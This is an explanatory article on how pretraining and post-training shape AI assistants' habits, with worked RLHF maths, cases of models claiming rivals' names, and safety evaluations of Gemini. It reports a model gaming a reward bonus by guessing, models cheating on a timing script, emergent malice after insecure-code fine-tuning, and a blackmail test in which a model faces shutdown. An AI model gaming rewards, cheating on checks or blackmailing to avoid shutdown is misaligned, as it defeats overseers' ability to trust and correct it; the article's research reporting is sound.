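# How post-training shapes what AI assistants say

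## How an assistant is trained, and four ways a habit can get into it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer people. The model takes in the text so far and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An assistant writes everything this way, so if it flatters its users or keeps using the same phrase, something made those tokens probable.

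Developers shape the probabilities in two broad phases. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text and becomes a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Once the assistant is in use, the developer, or a business that builds on the model, can also place written instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The user usually does not see them. A habit can enter at any of these points, and readers cannot tell which one from the finished sentence alone.

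### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a gardener types "Is it bad to water tomatoes at noon?"

A base model continues this as if it were the opening of a document. It might add the rest of a forum post, with a neighbour who swears that the droplets burn the leaves, and then replies that contradict one another. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives a real pair of outputs for a different prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

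Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brings about much of that change. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer and yₜ is token number t of that answer. The model is π, and π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability it gives to yₜ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The sign Σ adds up the logarithms over the whole answer. The loss would be zero for a model that gave every token of the example a probability of one. SFT also copies proportions. If 40% of the example answers to questions like the gardener's are flatly confident and 60% hedge, the loss is lowest for a model that mixes them in the same proportions.

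Contractors used to write these examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write answers and judge them. The SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test page, and the contractors made up others. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a pipeline at Amazon with 9 million SFT examples, all from public datasets, and the team commissioned no new human writing. Other models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, had written the answers in several of the datasets, so the new assistant learned partly by imitating older ones.

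After SFT, the model sometimes answers the gardener "No, go ahead, the leaves won't burn" and sometimes "It's usually fine, though in very hot weather some people prefer the morning." In preference training, a rater marks the better answer in a pair like this one, and the model is trained to give more answers like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that learns from many such comparisons to score answers in place of the raters. The assistant then generates answers, called rollouts, to new prompts, and a training algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of those that score well. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, says roughly that SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions, while preference training mostly changes style.

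InstructGPT's contractors compared answers to 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. Preference data now comes from a wider mix of sources. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes contracts of about half a million dollars with data vendors, side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT shows to its users, and thumbs-up buttons. Programs can also build pairs without a rater, for instance by ranking a correct solution to a maths problem above a wrong one. Much of the feedback comes from other AI models. Chang and colleagues again hired nobody, and used an existing open reward model to score rollouts on 75,815 prompts from a public dataset.

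Current pipelines also include reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Code either passes its tests or fails them, so this kind of training needs no reward model. Rufus-Air went through eight stages. It began with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages on tool use, and finally RLHF. The team put RLHF last because a learned reward is easy to game, and a late start gives the model less time to learn how. RLHF raised the model's win rate on creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the instruction-following and mathematics scores that the team monitored during the run changed by no more than 1.3 points. This fits the textbook's description of preference training as a matter of style. Still, every stage updates the same weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities, so training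 on mathematics can in principle change how the model answers a question about tomatoes.

Developers also feed rollouts back in as SFT data. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the practice through several models. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, the team sampled several answers to every prompt, fine-tuned on the ones the reward model scored highest, and began the next round with the best resulting models. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then ran a second SFT stage on the model's own filtered rollouts. For DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers trained more than ten specialist models as teachers. A single student model then wrote its own rollouts and learned to match the relevant teacher's probabilities token by token. Any of these methods can pass a quirk from one model to the next without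 a person ever writing it down.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort all these methods by the source of the text the model learns from. Training on supplied answers can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet produce reliably, while training on its own outputs adjusts what it already does.

The system prompt comes last and does not change the model's weights. A company with a gardening app might write "Answer in one sentence and leave out caveats", and the gardener would then read "No, go ahead." But the model follows that instruction because of its earlier training. Chang and colleagues trained their model on conversations in which the user challenges the system prompt, and rewarded answers that followed the prompt.

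### How a small preference becomes a large habit

Reward models rest on a formula that turns comparisons into scores, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(w beats l) = exp(r(x, w)) / (exp(r(x, w)) + exp(r(x, l))) = σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

P is the probability that a rater prefers answer w (the winner) to answer l (the loser). The reward r(x, w) is the score of answer w to prompt x, exp is the exponential function, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns any number u into a probability. P depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. If raters pick the confident tomato answer over the hedged one 55% of the time, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Raters do disagree on this scale. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from earlier projects with trained labellers.

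RLHF then looks for the model that maximises

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The model in training is π, and π₀ is the reference model, normally the assistant as it stood after SFT. E means the average over prompts x and over the answers y that π writes to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves away from π₀. The positive number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers want the penalty because it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

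This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of y = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and grows faster when β is smaller.

In the tomato example, the starting model gives the confident answer 40% of the time and the hedged one 60%. The reward gap is 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(0.2/0.1) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.67 (40 to 60) to 4.9, so the model now gives the confident answer about 83% of the time, although raters preferred it by only 55 to 45.

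It stops at 83% because of the penalty. At that point the average reward has risen by 0.086 and the penalty is 0.039. Going to 100% would increase the gain in reward to 0.12 but the penalty to 0.092, so the net gain would be smaller. The table gives the optimum for the same reward gap of 0.2 under other assumptions.

| Confident answers before | β | Confident answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
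| 40% | 1 | 45% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 64% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 83% |
| 40% | 0.05 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 28% |
| 0% | any | 0% |

In this example, the raters reported their preferences accurately and the reward model learned them exactly. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that RLHF with a KL penalty fails to reproduce the raters' proportions even when the reward model is perfect. Without the penalty, the assistant gives the majority answer every time, even if raters prefer it by only 51% to 49%.

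The last two rows show how much depends on the starting model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how training changes the frequency of any trait that an answer either has or lacks. The change includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the trait's frequency before training, so a trait that never appears stays at zero however much the raters would have liked it. On their account, optimisation enlarges a bias already in the reward and does not create one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, because some of the traits they wanted to add to a small Llama model, such as overconfidence, were absent from it. To introduce a trait, they first rewrote answers for 5% of the SFT prompts, then added preference pairs that favoured the trait, also for 5% of prompts.

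Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that the reward drops out, which leaves a loss on the answer pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)))

Training on this loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference model. For the tomato pair, the expression inside σ equals 0.2 when the confident answer's probability is 83%, so DPO has the same target as RLHF.

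### What the formula leaves out

The 83% is the optimum, which real training only approaches. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the exponential formula as an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates it only near the end of a long enough run, with a flexible enough model. If a team stopped training early, the gardener's assistant would end up somewhere between 40% and 83%.

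Training can also overshoot. Some teams train in rounds and use the model from each round as the reference model for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore take the confident answer to 97%, although each round alone looks mild. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference model gave better answers than using a low β, so the equivalence applies to the reward model's score but not to answer quality. Other teams drop the penalty. Chang and colleagues set it to zero for reinforcement learning on reasoning, so the formula no longer has a stopping point. How far the model moves then depends on the length of the run and the algorithm's limits on each update.

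The formula also treats each prompt separately, which is a larger limitation for anyone trying to trace a habit, because a real model answers all prompts with one set of weights. If raters reward confidence about gardening, answers about medicine may become more confident too, and the mathematics above does not predict how far the change will spread.

The reward is also a mixture, which Bhalla and colleagues write as a sum of terms, one for each quality an answer can have. They point out that some of these qualities correlate with the raters' choices without being the reason for them. Suppose raters want clear answers, and clear answers tend to sound confident. The reward model then rewards confidence too, and the exponential formula amplifies both.

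### Four origins

A habit in an assistant's output can have any of four origins, and the confident tomato answer could have each of them.

- Inherited behaviour is behaviour that the base model already had and post-training left in place. Gardening forums are full of flat assertions, and a base model learns from them.
- Specified behaviour is behaviour that the developer decided on and trained for. The developer may have told raters to prefer direct answers, or written directness into a document that guides training, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude.
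- A side effect of post-training is behaviour that post-training caused although nobody decided on it. The jump from 40% to 83% belongs here if no one set out to make the model more confident.
- Instructed behaviour comes from the system prompt and disappears when the operator removes the prompt.

Side effects are the least familiar of these, and Chang and colleagues report a clear example. When they trained their model to search the web, an early version of the reward included a bonus for ending with an answer in the required format. The model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed it.

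Post-training can make a habit more common without anyone choosing it. People who argue about an odd output often overlook this and assume that the habit either emerged in pretraining or was chosen by the company. The pretraining explanation has a respectable theory behind it. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, held that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Lambert's own view is close to that, with post-training drawing out what is already there, but Lambert leaves open whether very large runs of reinforcement learning also teach new abilities. Even if the theory is right about knowledge, it doesn't explain how often a model will use each of the many manners it knows. In the tomato example, the model could write both answers from the start, and preference training doubled the share of confident ones without anyone deciding that it should. Neither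 explanation accounts for the goblins either, which spread to other ChatGPT personalities because of a reward for one.

The company is still responsible for these habits, because it picked the raters, the reward model and β. The four labels describe what caused a habit, which affects how a developer can fix it. A developer can reverse a behaviour it specified by changing the specification, but to fix a side effect it has to search its data and rewards for a cause it didn't intend. A developer that finds a side effect and releases the model anyway has tolerated the habit, which is different from training for it.

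Outsiders have trouble telling these two apart. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, but Lambert observes that the path from such a document through the training data to the model's behaviour is largely unaudited. An output that matches the document might have another cause, and a company can also train for things it never published.

One output can have several origins at once. The trained tomato model would have given some of its confident answers without preference training, and those may come partly from forum posts and partly from the SFT examples. We can't credit 40 points to the starting model and 43 to the raters as if they were independent, because the raters' effect depends on how often the model was confident to begin with. The table shows that if the model had started at 5%, the same raters would have added 23 points instead of 43. The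 app's system prompt can then raise the share of confident answers further. When an assistant promises to finish a job by Friday, its certainty may come from all of these sources.

One company can specify a habit that then enters another company's model as a side effect. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned open models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and the models became markedly more neutral on political questions. They write that this is probably because the answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended towards neutral replies and refusals. OpenAI may have specified that neutrality for GPT-3.5, but it is a side effect in a model that someone else fine-tunes on those conversations for general helpfulness.

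## Assistants that say they are ChatGPT, and other habits from pretraining

Few users will notice when an assistant picks up another company's political neutrality, but they do notice when it picks up that company's name. In December 2023, a user of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a screenshot of it declining a request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy". Igor Babuschkin, a researcher at xAI, replied that the web is full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI had accidentally collected some with its web data, The Hindu reported.

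No company would deliberately train its assistant to say it is a competitor's product, or tell it to in a system prompt. That leaves two of the four origins. The assistant either picked up the wrong name in pretraining or learned it by accident in post-training.

### The cases

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected early examples in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who wanted technical details to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed public training data that contained OpenAI links. Google's Bard, asked in Chinese, answered that Baidu had developed it, and still said so when the user switched to English. The team then questioned 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves.

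The best-known case is DeepSeek. Neowin reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, answered "What model are you?" with "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". When an editor at TechRadar asked DeepSeek whether it was smarter than Gemini, it repeatedly called itself ChatGPT in a long answer. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* presented this as possible proof of OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's models. But when another editor asked "Are you ChatGPT?", the assistant said no.

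Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, told DeepSeek's R1 a science-fiction story about an AI called John and then asked R1 who had contributed to its own development. The reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers included a plan to clarify that it was "an AI created by OpenAI".

By 2026 the confusion had spread to many more names. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, tested 102 models with 32 prompts in English and Chinese, without a system prompt. Its results section reports that 38 models named a rival at least once, though its introduction gives the number as 36. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of wrong names, 77%. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a rate of 39% and introduced itself as Claude in reply to just "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself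 correctly in English, but in Chinese it called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and named DeepSeek as its developer on another.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used riddles and stories to ask models indirectly who had developed them. One prompt asked the model to complete a museum label about its developer. If the model dodged, the questioner followed up up to three times. Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%, the highest being for MiniMax-M2.5, and most of the false claims pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge classified all the conversations, and Krishna and Jain found it inconsistent at separating direct claims from hedged or role-played ones.

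### Where the wrong name comes from

DeepSeek's explanation resembles xAI's. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they pretrained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek also said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output. The web-page explanation covers only pretraining, not the source of V3's SFT answers, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1.

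An assistant may claim to be a rival's model because it went through SFT on that model's outputs, which is the explanation the rivals favour. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Anthropic later accused operators with links to Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million between April and June 2026. Developers call training on another model's outputs distillation. If nobody filters the collected answers, sentences such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" go into the training set.

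A third explanation is that the system prompt didn't contain the model's name. This can explain when a model gets its name wrong, but not which wrong name it gives. The LessWrong survey left out another 25 models because every available provider inserted a hidden system prompt, which could have told the model what it was. Adding the correct name to the system prompt and asking again would show whether the prompt can suppress the mistake, but not how "ChatGPT" became the model's default.

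Pretraining and distillation are harder to tell apart, but they predict different mistakes. If the name comes from web text, the model should name whichever assistant people were writing about in that language at the time. Several cases fit this prediction. Bard named Baidu, the maker of a leading Chinese chatbot, when the question was in Chinese, and Sonnet 4.6 named DeepSeek. One commenter on the survey added that models with pretraining data from before 2022, and no name in their SFT data, will claim to be Siri or Alexa. The same commenter thought it extremely unlikely that every such mistake comes from training on the other model's outputs. If it did, Sonnet 4.6's answers would mean that Anthropic had trained Claude on DeepSeek's outputs.

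A model that learned its name through distillation should consistently name its teacher and share some of its other traits. Kimi K2.5 fits this pattern better. It calls itself Claude even in English, where ChatGPT has had far more publicity, and the survey mentions earlier reports of other Claude-like traits. Anthropic has also accused Kimi's developer of distilling Claude. Distillation is therefore the more likely explanation for Kimi, though Anthropic is an interested party and an accusation doesn't always explain the name. The alleged campaign of April to June 2026 can't be why Qwen3 Coder Flash calls itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Alibaba released the Qwen model in 2025.

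Li and colleagues tested for copying by comparing the confused models' outputs with those of the models they claimed to be. The output distributions were quite different, and the team concluded that the cause was hallucination, not copying. This is good evidence against rebranding, in which a company sells another company's model under a new name. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a model that learned from some of ChatGPT's answers on top of its own pretraining could still write quite differently from ChatGPT.

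Only the developer can run the decisive experiment, which is to prompt the base model for its name before any post-training, then fine-tune two copies, one with the suspect SFT answers and one without. If both copies output "ChatGPT", the name came from pretraining. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek has reported such a comparison.

An outsider learns even less about a model's training when it names itself correctly than when it gets the name wrong. In Krishna and Jain's test, the rate of direct false claims fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the later versions harder on their identity, but they haven't confirmed it. Such training can correct the name without removing anything else the model learned from a rival. It can also fail to carry over between languages. In ZenMux's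 *Data Explorer*, a vendor's comparison of models in ten languages, a model called hy3-preview identified itself correctly 98% of the time in Chinese and 1% in French.

### How much of the assistant is already in the base model

If a base model can supply a name, it might supply most of the assistant. Two experiments from 2023 made the case for this.

*LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The paper argued that so few examples could hardly have taught the model much, and that fine-tuning had mainly shown it which format and style to use.

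In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write an answer. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the same prompt and preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were largely matters of style, such as greetings, transitions, and the openings of warnings and refusals. The team also got base models to answer like assistants without fine-tuning by putting three example conversations and a short instruction before the question.

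The percentages understate the effect of post-training. Suppose a tuned model writes "I'm DeepSeek, an AI assistant created by DeepSeek", where the base model would have put "ChatGPT" after "I'm". Given the first "DeepSeek", the base model would probably predict all the words that follow, including the second "DeepSeek". Only one word in eight has shifted, but it changes the answer to the user's question. Refusals work the same way, because even a base model will usually go on to refuse after "I'm sorry, but".

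Later results support part of the 2023 view. Guo and colleagues published scores for R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, and for the finished R1, which also went through SFT and training on general preferences. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, R1-Zero scored 88.8 and R1 scored 90.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The stages that made the judge prefer R1's answers so much more often added little to its knowledge. Guo and colleagues also credit the base model with much of the potential for complex reasoning that reinforcement learning brought out.

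Whether post-training can also teach new abilities is less settled. Language models have struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. But when Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on hard chess puzzles, the models appeared to learn to solve them from scratch.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

*LIMA* described the base model as a store of knowledge with many possible formats. *The persona selection model* (2026), a long post by researchers at Anthropic, describes it as an author with many possible characters. To predict a novel or a forum thread, a model has to predict what particular people would write, so in pretraining it learns to imitate a huge range of them, along with fictional robots and real chatbots. Post-training then narrows the range to one character, the Assistant, and refines it. The post treats this as a form of Bayesian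 updating, which can be written as

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

Here x is a training prompt and y is the answer that training rewards. P(character) is the weight the model gave to a character beforehand, and the last factor is the probability that this character would answer x with y. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that pretraining leaves a model with 95% of the weight on "this assistant is ChatGPT" and 5% on "this assistant is DeepSeek". Training on thousands of polite answers about tomatoes leaves the odds at 19 to 1 for ChatGPT, because the answers fit both characters equally well. Then the developer adds one example containing the words "I'm DeepSeek". If the DeepSeek character would write this 90% of the time and the ChatGPT character 0.1% of the time, the odds shift by a factor of 900, giving DeepSeek about 98%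 of the weight. Real training doesn't update this neatly, but the calculation shows how a long post-training run could leave a wrong name in place and how a few targeted examples could correct it.

The main evidence for the theory is that training on narrow data can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people when asked about other topics. After training on archaic names for birds, a model claimed that the United States had 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. Both results make sense if training makes a model more likely to act like the sort of character who would have written the examples. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answers no longer suggest malice, and the broad effect goes away.

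Models' internal representations also provide evidence for the theory. Researchers have found representations of traits such as sycophancy that are active both when a model reads about people with the trait and when the assistant shows it. Strengthening such a representation makes the assistant show the trait more. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the extracted features were specific to the post-trained model. The post acknowledges that this evidence may make the theory look stronger than it is, since the tools may be better at finding representations that date from pretraining.

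One commenter objected that the theory would have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If Betley's models had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said that training had selected the character of a well-meaning but sloppy programmer. One of the authors replied that the training examples are stranger than ordinary sloppiness, because the model fills in a few lines of code and adds a vulnerability every time for no apparent reason. The author added that the theory only has to predict that malice becomes more common, and it did become more common. The reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the theory gives no way to calculate its size, and the commenter was right that predictions made in advance would count for more.

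Other objections concern how much the theory leaves out. The post reports a result that is hard to explain if post-training only picks a character. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model gave the result that led to the puzzle a probability of 88%, and the other result 1%. Across many such pairs, the base model gave each result about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions of what the user would write, as well as what the Assistant would say. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text. Several commenters expect the theory to hold less well as companies do more reinforcement learning. The researchers agree that this is plausible, although they saw no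 sign of it during 2025.

The theory has a more basic limitation when used to trace where a habit came from. A base model that can imitate a flatterer may not do so often. If flattery becomes more frequent during post-training and nobody chose that, the increase is a side effect, as with the confident tomato answers.

### Stories about good and bad AIs

If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, stories about treacherous machines might make real assistants behave worse. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding synthetic documents about AIs to the training data. Models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the better of two actions in about 60% of test questions, compared with about 75% for models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

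*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same idea on a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Midtraining is extra next-token training on selected documents between pretraining and post-training. The OpenAI team gave one copy of the model 230,000 of Tice's documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. A second copy got the same number of documents in which AIs behave badly, and a third got none. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not safety training, which could have masked the effect.

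The documents still made a difference on multiple-choice questions similar to the scenarios in the documents. The copy with good examples scored highest and the copy with bad examples lowest, though the gaps were smaller than Tice's. On questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety, the gap was even smaller.

On tests less closely related to the documents, the models did not rank in the expected order. The team ran seven chat evaluations, on topics including deception, sabotage of oversight and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. The copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of them. The copy trained on good examples did better on a test of blackmail, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they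 could only pass by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning affected results on these broader tests more than the documents did, and scores on every chat evaluation except blackmail improved as it went on.

OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents of either kind make AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic, which helps the model learn good behaviour later. The team also allows that 340 million tokens may be too few, that such documents might work better earlier in pretraining, and that the models may have become better at recognising a test. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Tice and colleagues, but it does show that a disposition from before post-training can fade even when nobody trains against it. The names models call themselves seem to be more durable, perhaps because reinforcement learning on mathematics somewhat rewards careful and honest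 work, while the reward never depends on the name a model uses.

### Base models that have read earlier chatbots

Researchers can check whether a habit comes from pretraining by looking for it in the base model. This worked fairly well for the models of 2023. Meta's pretraining data for Llama 2 ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So when Lin and colleagues found that the base model agreed with the chat model on most tokens, the base model could not have learned this from ChatGPT's answers.

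Newer base models are trained on a lot of text from earlier assistants. DeepSeek added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but the training data still included pages full of answers from OpenAI's models. *The persona selection model* notes that text about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants play. It adds that when an assistant expresses emotion without being specifically trained to, it is probably imitating pretraining text, especially text from previous assistants.

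A habit that one company calls "inherited" from pretraining may have begun in another company's post-training. Suppose a new base model, given a question in chat format, answers in a balanced tone and says that it is ChatGPT. The company that trained it would call both habits inherited, because they were there before its own post-training began. But OpenAI chose the name, and it may have trained for the balanced tone or produced it by accident through its raters' preferences. Both habits then reached the new model through web text in its pretraining data.

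Comparing base models of different ages can help show where a habit came from. If a habit is rare in base models with data from before ChatGPT and common in later ones of similar size, chatbot text is the likely source. If it is equally common in both, people were probably writing that way already. Newer base models also differ in the quality and mix of their other data, so the comparison is imperfect, and most companies don't release their base models. Claiming to be ChatGPT is the easiest habit to trace, since nobody on the web was calling themselves that before November 2022. People hedged, flattered and wrote tidy lists long before chatbots existed, so a recent base model could have learned these habits from people or from an earlier assistant.

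## Traits of Gemini and Beam before and after reinforcement learning

A developer can find out which stage of post-training gave an assistant a habit by saving a copy of the model after SFT (a checkpoint) and comparing it with the finished model. If both show the habit equally often, the later stages had no lasting effect on how common it is.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that two Gemini models behaved much the same on safety-related tests before and after the training stages that follow SFT. Reflection, a company that releases its models' weights for anyone to download, described its first model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection also found the SFT checkpoint a useful guide to the finished model, but reported that reinforcement learning dramatically changed how often some behaviours occurred.

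### Gemini with fine-tuning only

The Google DeepMind interpretability researchers started from pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained both only on Gemini's own mixture of SFT examples. They then ran the same tests on these models and on the production versions.

Some of the tests were dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool, each shortened to a single prompt. The rater, another AI model, judged how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware of being tested. Other prompts measured how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a programming task, the models had to speed up an algorithm while a script they couldn't edit timed the result, and the rater counted how often they cheated. The team also took 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from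 users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and had raters look for unwanted behaviour in the models' answers and reasoning.

The team found the scores of the SFT-only and production models "remarkably similar", which it had not expected. The cheating result is perhaps the most surprising, because one would expect a model to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, as Amazon's Rufus-Air did when it guessed answers to get a bonus. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene.

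They limited the claim to Gemini and warned that it might not hold for future versions. They also noted that many of the behaviours their raters flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms, which can hide a real difference between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT-only model shows a behaviour in 1% of conversations and the production model in 2%. If the rater also wrongly flags 8% of the remaining conversations in both cases, the chart will show about 9% and 10%, so the two bars will look almost the same even though the behaviour has doubled.

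One reader of the post suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the result would reflect Google's weak reinforcement learning rather than a general truth about SFT. The only evidence the reader gave was an impression that Gemini resembles Microsoft's early Bing chatbot more than it resembles Claude or GPT models. But the comparison can't rule this out, because the traits would look the same whether reinforcement learning couldn't change them or Google never tried to change them with it. The same reader thought that the Petri tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning does affect. For example, single-prompt dilemmas can't reveal a habit that develops over a long conversation.

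Another reader asked how much of the effect came from SFT and how much from pretraining. The experiment doesn't separate them, since both versions of each model had gone through pretraining and SFT. A third asked whether "SFT" included training on the answers of a model that had been following a system prompt. If it did, some of the SFT checkpoint's traits might have started as instructed behaviour that it learned to show without the prompt.

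### Swapping the answers

Engels and Nanda (2026), who are on the same Google DeepMind team, report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that when SFT causes a trait, deleting the example answers that show it is often a surprisingly poor remedy. To find out why, they studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT and some other models lack.

One trait was doubt about the date. Google DeepMind tested for it with 800 prompts that asked Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026, and Gemini sometimes treated the date as false. A model has no built-in way to tell the current date and its pretraining data stops at some point, so such a document can look as if it comes from the future. The trait may not be especially distinctive of Google's models. In one commenter's quick test, two of Google's open Gemma models showed it, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

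The second was expressions of negative emotion, such as frustration or distress. The third was blackmail, in a test from Anthropic that Engels and Nanda call highly contrived. In the test, the model handles a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

Engels and Nanda call these "hereditary traits" because SFT can pass them from the teacher, the model that wrote the example answers, to the student that imitates those answers. Despite the name, a trait passed on unintentionally in this way is a side effect of post-training, not inherited behaviour.

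A trait could persist after filtering for several reasons. The filter might miss mild versions of it. The remaining answers might carry the trait in patterns unrelated to their meaning, or suggest the kind of character who would have it. The SFT data might not establish how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Or pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that ordinary SFT data would not remove it.

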